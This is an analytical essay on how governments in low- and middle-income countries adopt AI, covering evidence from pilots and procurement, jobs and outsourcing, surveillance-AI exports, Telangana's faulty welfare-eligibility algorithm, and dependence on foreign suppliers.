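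The number of licences is weak evidence of use, because a supplier may give away the first year or a donor may pay for it. Renewal at full price is better evidence, because by then the agency knows whether its staff use the tool and has to give up something else to keep it. If most of the first buyers renew in 2027 and 2028, forecasters should raise this estimate and probably the one for individual use. If many buyers let their licences lapse, the estimate for individual use needn't fall, because staff may have gone back to free chatbots.

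**Back-office systems.** Many agencies already have systems to which they could add AI. The World Bank finds that management information systems, the databases agencies use to run their programmes, are widespread in countries at every income level, although AI is not. Adding a model to one of these systems is like changing a letter that a city already sends, and the American cities adopted such changes far more often than they adopted new letters. Procurement records show that governments in poorer countries have mostly bought AI for internal work.

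This estimate could be too high if officials don't use the systems' results, as happened with the predictions of corruption in Brazilian municipalities. A tax authority could report what share of the firms flagged by its model it audited, and whether those audits recovered more money than audits of randomly chosen firms. If the share were 5% three years after launch, adoption would be very low even though the authority had a system.

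The pilot record applies most directly to front-end services, because they need money, devices and trained staff in thousands of places. Early figures for AI look similar to those for earlier tools. The survey that found almost no community-health-worker programmes integrated with the public system also found that two-thirds of the non-profits thought the systems they worked in weren't ready for AI, according to Fairless. These organisations see the problem up close, though they may judge public systems harshly.

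The downward adjustment should be small for services that use a channel the government already runs, as India's monsoon forecasts did, and much larger for a stand-alone app for nurses, even if the app's software is more impressive.

The best test would be to list every AI pilot that began in a few countries in 2025 and check, two years after each grant ended, whether the pilot was still running on government money. If a third of them were, this section's starting range of 8–27% would be too low, and forecasters should conclude that much of the old pattern doesn't apply to AI. If fewer than 5% were, the range would be too high, and forecasters should also put more weight on the capped path.

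**Measured benefit.** This estimate should be the lowest, because a service must reach people and then help them. As a made-up example, if a service has a 40% chance of reaching most clinics and a 40% chance of measurably improving health when the ministry runs it, the chance of both is 16%. There is little evidence on whether such services improve health. Fairless reports that an update to the health-worker survey documented 44 programmes, only a few of which were being rigorously evaluated.

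Low confidence that a service has a measured benefit doesn't imply that it has none, because many useful services will never have a good study. The share with proven benefits will therefore be smaller than the share that help. One large randomised rollout by a ministry's own staff could change the estimate of proven benefits more than any number of user counts. If it found fewer treatment failures across ordinary public clinics, forecasters should raise their estimate for similar tools, even if hardly any clinics used them yet. If it found heavy use but no improvement, they should lower it, however fast the tool was spreading.

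## Who would receive the benefits, and who would bear the risks?

If public institutions adopt AI slowly, people in poorer countries will wait longer for benefits that depend on those institutions, such as better clinics and schools. Fraud, false information and the loss of outsourced work don't depend on a ministry's budget, so they can arrive without that delay. Slow adoption by governments would also hold back some harms, such as the use of AI to track protesters or errors by AI systems that wrongly stop people's welfare payments.

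### Which effects need a public institution?

| | Needs a public institution | Can reach people without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | Better care in public clinics, better teaching in public schools, faster court cases | Private use of chatbots, tutoring and health advice by phone |
| **Risks** | Government surveillance, wrongful loss of welfare | Fraud, cyberattacks, false information, lost outsourcing work |

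Slow public adoption delays benefits such as AI tools for nurses, but not harms such as fraud. A fraudster needs only a victim with a phone and a model that writes the victim's language well. Better AI support for Swahili is therefore as useful to a fraudster as to a nurse, and the fraudster can start using it the day it is released.

Protection against these risks often needs institutions. According to the World Bank, Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations in 2025, while Europe had 139. That is one for every 23 million Africans and one for every 5.4 million Europeans, though these counts don't show how much each organisation does. Protection can be inexpensive. In South Africa, people who received fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months became better at spotting new false claims, particularly if they were paid to read them. But somebody would have to fund the messages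 every year, and many pilots fail to secure continued funding.

Cyberattacks are a partial exception to the pattern, because they can disrupt a government that relies on computers more than one that still uses paper. In 2022, a ransomware attack hit several ministries in Costa Rica, and the government declared a national emergency.

The timing of benefits can decide whether a country gains from AI over a given period. Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs a country US$50 million a year from 2027, and AI in public services is worth US$150 million a year once it is in national use. If national use begins in 2029, the country is US$700 million better off by the end of 2036. If it begins in 2035, the country is US$200 million worse off. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

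### Jobs and growth

Generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones, according to the World Bank. These are the shares of jobs whose tasks AI could largely do, so they don't predict how many people will lose work. They also depend on the threshold researchers set for counting an occupation as exposed to generative AI. Roughly a quarter of all occupations meet it in the underlying study, and studies with a lower threshold report much higher shares.

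AI could raise productivity in another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries, according to a World Bank press release (2026). Poorer countries therefore appear to have most of the potential gain of high-income countries and less than a third of the risk. But the gain depends on local employers adopting AI, whereas a call centre in Manila could lose its contract because a bank in London has adopted it.

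The evidence on outsourcing is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but other studies have found that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect. Across 84 economies, online advertisements for jobs that AI could do fell after ChatGPT's launch in high-income countries, while the effect elsewhere was too small to distinguish from zero. In South Asia, however, monthly job listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace, and the World Bank found that hiring slowed more at firms with close ties to foreign markets. One would expect this difference if foreign customers' adoption of AI matters more than local adoption.

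These jobs are few, but they matter to the wider economy. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance accounted for only 2% of employment between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth.

AI could raise growth in both advanced and developing economies while making poorer countries take much longer to catch up. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises average yearly potential growth (the growth an economy can sustain) in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies' lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so the time their output takes to double relative to that of advanced economies would rise from about 25 years to about 56.

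The scenario is hard to take literally. If AI had added nothing to growth by the end of 2026, advanced economies would need an extra eight percentage points of growth a year from 2027 to 2029 to raise the decade's average by as much as the scenario assumes. In the least optimistic scenario, they grow 1.3% a year, a tenth of a point above the baseline. The Bank urges caution about the estimates.

About two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains between advanced and developing economies comes from wider AI adoption in advanced economies. For example, if AI raised productivity by 2% in advanced economies and 1% in developing ones, equal adoption would increase the gain in developing economies to about 1.7%. This calculation assumes that new users would benefit as much as existing ones, which may be too optimistic.

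### Surveillance systems

Governments have already bought surveillance AI on a large scale. Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace listed at least 75 countries using it. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) started from that index's sources, added deals from company websites and news reports, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China made 250 of the sales and the United States made 215.

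Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 surveillance AI deals each and the other countries 8.5. The study's summary says autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import surveillance AI, but this is true only relative to other advanced technologies, such as robotics. After adjusting for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy those other technologies from a given country. For surveillance AI, the difference was only about half a point.

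Compared with its other technology exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no measurable difference of this kind. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no such increase in mature democracies or in purchases of other advanced technologies.

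The data record purchases rather than lasting use. They may miss deals that companies didn't announce, prices are known for only about 5% of the recorded deals, and some buyers were private firms. Police cameras can break or go unwatched, so a surveillance project can fail after launch like any other. Even so, the link with unrest is good evidence that some governments buy these systems for political control.

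### Telangana's welfare checks

Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to check who qualifies for welfare, went from pilot to wide use in about two years. Posidex built it for the Hyderabad police in 2016. The state piloted it in its food programme that year and had extended it to most state welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's journalistic investigation *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024).

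The system searches up to 30 government databases for anything that would disqualify a family from subsidised food, such as a car or a government job. Names and addresses vary between databases, so it uses machine learning to link records that appear to belong to the same person. It matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and in 2021 officials refused the family a food card. A charity helped Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, find the car's real owner. Officials then admitted the mistake but refused the card again, saying the family earned too much, which the reporters found was also wrong.

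It is hard to say how many families lost food because of such errors. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but the food programme began using the system only in 2016, and many of the families may have been ineligible. The best evidence comes from the in-person check of all the cancelled cards that India's Supreme Court ordered in 2022 (Deccan Herald, *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*). By that July, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications for a new check and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. If they approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back.

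The Pulitzer Center article treats 7.5% as the minimum share of cards that the state wrongly rejected. The true share could be lower, because only about a quarter of the families applied, and they probably had stronger claims than those who didn't. It could also be higher, because some eligible families may not have known they could apply, and Bee's experience suggests that officials wrongly refused others. The state said the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases and that it had corrected most of these errors.

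Officials could overrule the software, but they had to give reasons and evidence, so agreeing with it was less work. Requiring a human to make the final decision is weak protection when disagreeing takes more effort.

The state argued that the old checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That could be true, and a fair evaluation would compare wrongful refusals under both methods, but neither the state nor Posidex had published the data needed. The state also refused to release the software's code because the company had rights over it. The researcher David Nolan argues in Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder for outsiders to investigate. He also told the journalists that a state has to justify a system's cost by finding enough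 fraud, which can push it towards settings that exclude more eligible people.

Despite the criticism, Telangana was using the system again to issue new ration cards, after receiving about two million applications, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. A different system in the state of Haryana wrongly listed thousands of living people as dead, and some lost their pensions, according to The Reporters' Collective.

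### Does political demand predict scale better than proven benefit?

Political demand probably predicts scale better than proven benefit does, though the evidence is thin. In three examples, officials had reasons to act that had little to do with measured results. Telangana expanded its system without publishing proof that it was accurate or saved money. Kenya's government hired 18,000 contract teachers before the trial of the idea had finished. American cities were almost as likely to adopt messages that had failed in trials as ones that had worked.

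A competing explanation is that surveillance and welfare checks are back-office systems, which are easier to expand than frontline tools regardless of what politicians want. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare systems that are equally cheap and easy to run but differ in how much leaders want them.

In one such comparison, Brazil's models for predicting municipal corruption are also back-office systems, but the authorities have not yet used them for enforcement. Politicians have the power to oppose a model that flags them, while most food-card holders have little. This fits the political explanation, but it is a single case, and the authorities may have had other reasons for not using the models.

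A system with political support can also benefit the public. India's monsoon forecasts were cheap and probably useful, and they reached 38 million farmers, many of them voters. People forecasting AI diffusion should therefore ask who wants a system and who could block it, but they shouldn't assume that political support means the system is harmful.

### When slow adoption helps

A government that waits can avoid other countries' mistakes. A UK model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 was much less accurate when researchers tested it on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A Vietnamese hospital that had adopted it immediately might have sent seriously ill people home. AI eye screening in Thailand improved greatly after early problems, so clinics that waited could have started with a better system.

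But waiting helps only if somebody tests the tools locally in the meantime. Researchers found the British model's weakness because they had Vietnamese data to test it on. A ministry that waits five years without testing will have newer software to choose from but may know no more about how well it works in its own clinics.

Slow public adoption also matters less to people whom public services never reached, if cheap tools can reach them directly. Several of these tools run on basic phones:

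- **Rori** tutors children in maths by text message. In a randomised trial in Ghana, two half-hour sessions a week over eight months raised scores by roughly the equivalent of a year of schooling, at a running cost of about US$5 per pupil.
- **PROMPTS** answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought care more often. More than three million people have enrolled.
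- **Ask Viamo Anything** answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers need neither internet access nor the ability to read.

A family with no doctor nearby may have no other source of medical advice, so even an imperfect chatbot could be valuable, although no one is there to catch its errors. But such tools often depend on public services, since a mother who follows a chatbot's advice to seek care still needs a clinic with staff and medicine.

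### Gaps within countries

Even where AI is available, people who are already doing well may gain the most. The World Bank describes a WhatsApp assistant that advised Kenyan small-business owners on matters such as stock and marketing. It improved results for businesses that were already doing well and worsened them for those that were struggling. Owners of the weaker businesses tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit them, while owners of the stronger ones kept asking questions until they got advice they could use. Both groups already had access to the assistant, so free access would not have closed this gap.

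AI has also created work, though not always good work. In 2023 some Kenyans who labelled data to train AI models earned between US$1.32 and US$2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about US$1.20. Some of them had to look at disturbing material.

Women can miss out when a system relies on records in men's names. India's Kilkari service often had a male relative's phone number instead of the mother's. Lenders in several countries use AI to assess borrowers from their mobile-money and phone records, which can help people who have never had a bank account. But a woman who sends money through her husband's account builds no record of her own. Women may also have to deal with a system's errors. Telangana issues food cards to the oldest woman in each family, so when the software wrongly recorded Syed Ali as owning a car, his widow had to contest the resulting decision.

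Language gaps may now be smaller in chatbots than in social media moderation. Language models answer typed questions in Kinyarwanda well, but Meta, which owns Facebook, moderates content in only a fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. The World Bank expects automated moderation to make more mistakes in languages such as Amharic and Burmese, missing hate speech and flagging legitimate posts. Better models could reduce these errors, but a company would still have to decide that moderating content in a small language was worth the cost.

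### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A few countries, mainly the United States and China, control most of the chips, data centres and advanced models that AI services need. Dependence on another country is a wider problem than one ministry's dependence on one contractor, because a foreign government can cut off every supplier under its control at once. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018, and China has announced controls on rare earths and the technology for processing them.

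Some governments have responded by trying to build their own chips, data centres and models, a goal often called AI sovereignty. The World Bank considers this unrealistic for most countries. The largest American companies expect to spend more than US$750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Thailand's yearly output. A country that builds its own data centre will usually still need foreign chips. The money would also come from the same budget that funds clinics and schools.

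The Bank prefers a mixture of suppliers, along with open models run on regional computers that several countries share. Developers of open models publish the trained model for others to download, so a ministry with its own copy could keep using it after a dispute with the country where it was made, at least until the hardware wore out. The aid cuts of 2025 showed that a system run by another government can disappear very quickly.

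This approach also has drawbacks. Systems from different countries may not work well together, and neighbouring governments would have to agree on who pays for the shared computers. Developers have also been releasing a smaller share of leading models openly since 2020.

Relying on a foreign AI supplier becomes riskier as adoption succeeds. If the supplier withdrew, a country whose clinics barely used AI would hardly notice, but one whose hospitals and tax office relied on it every day could lose both services at once. By then, the country might have too few staff who still knew how to do the work without AI.
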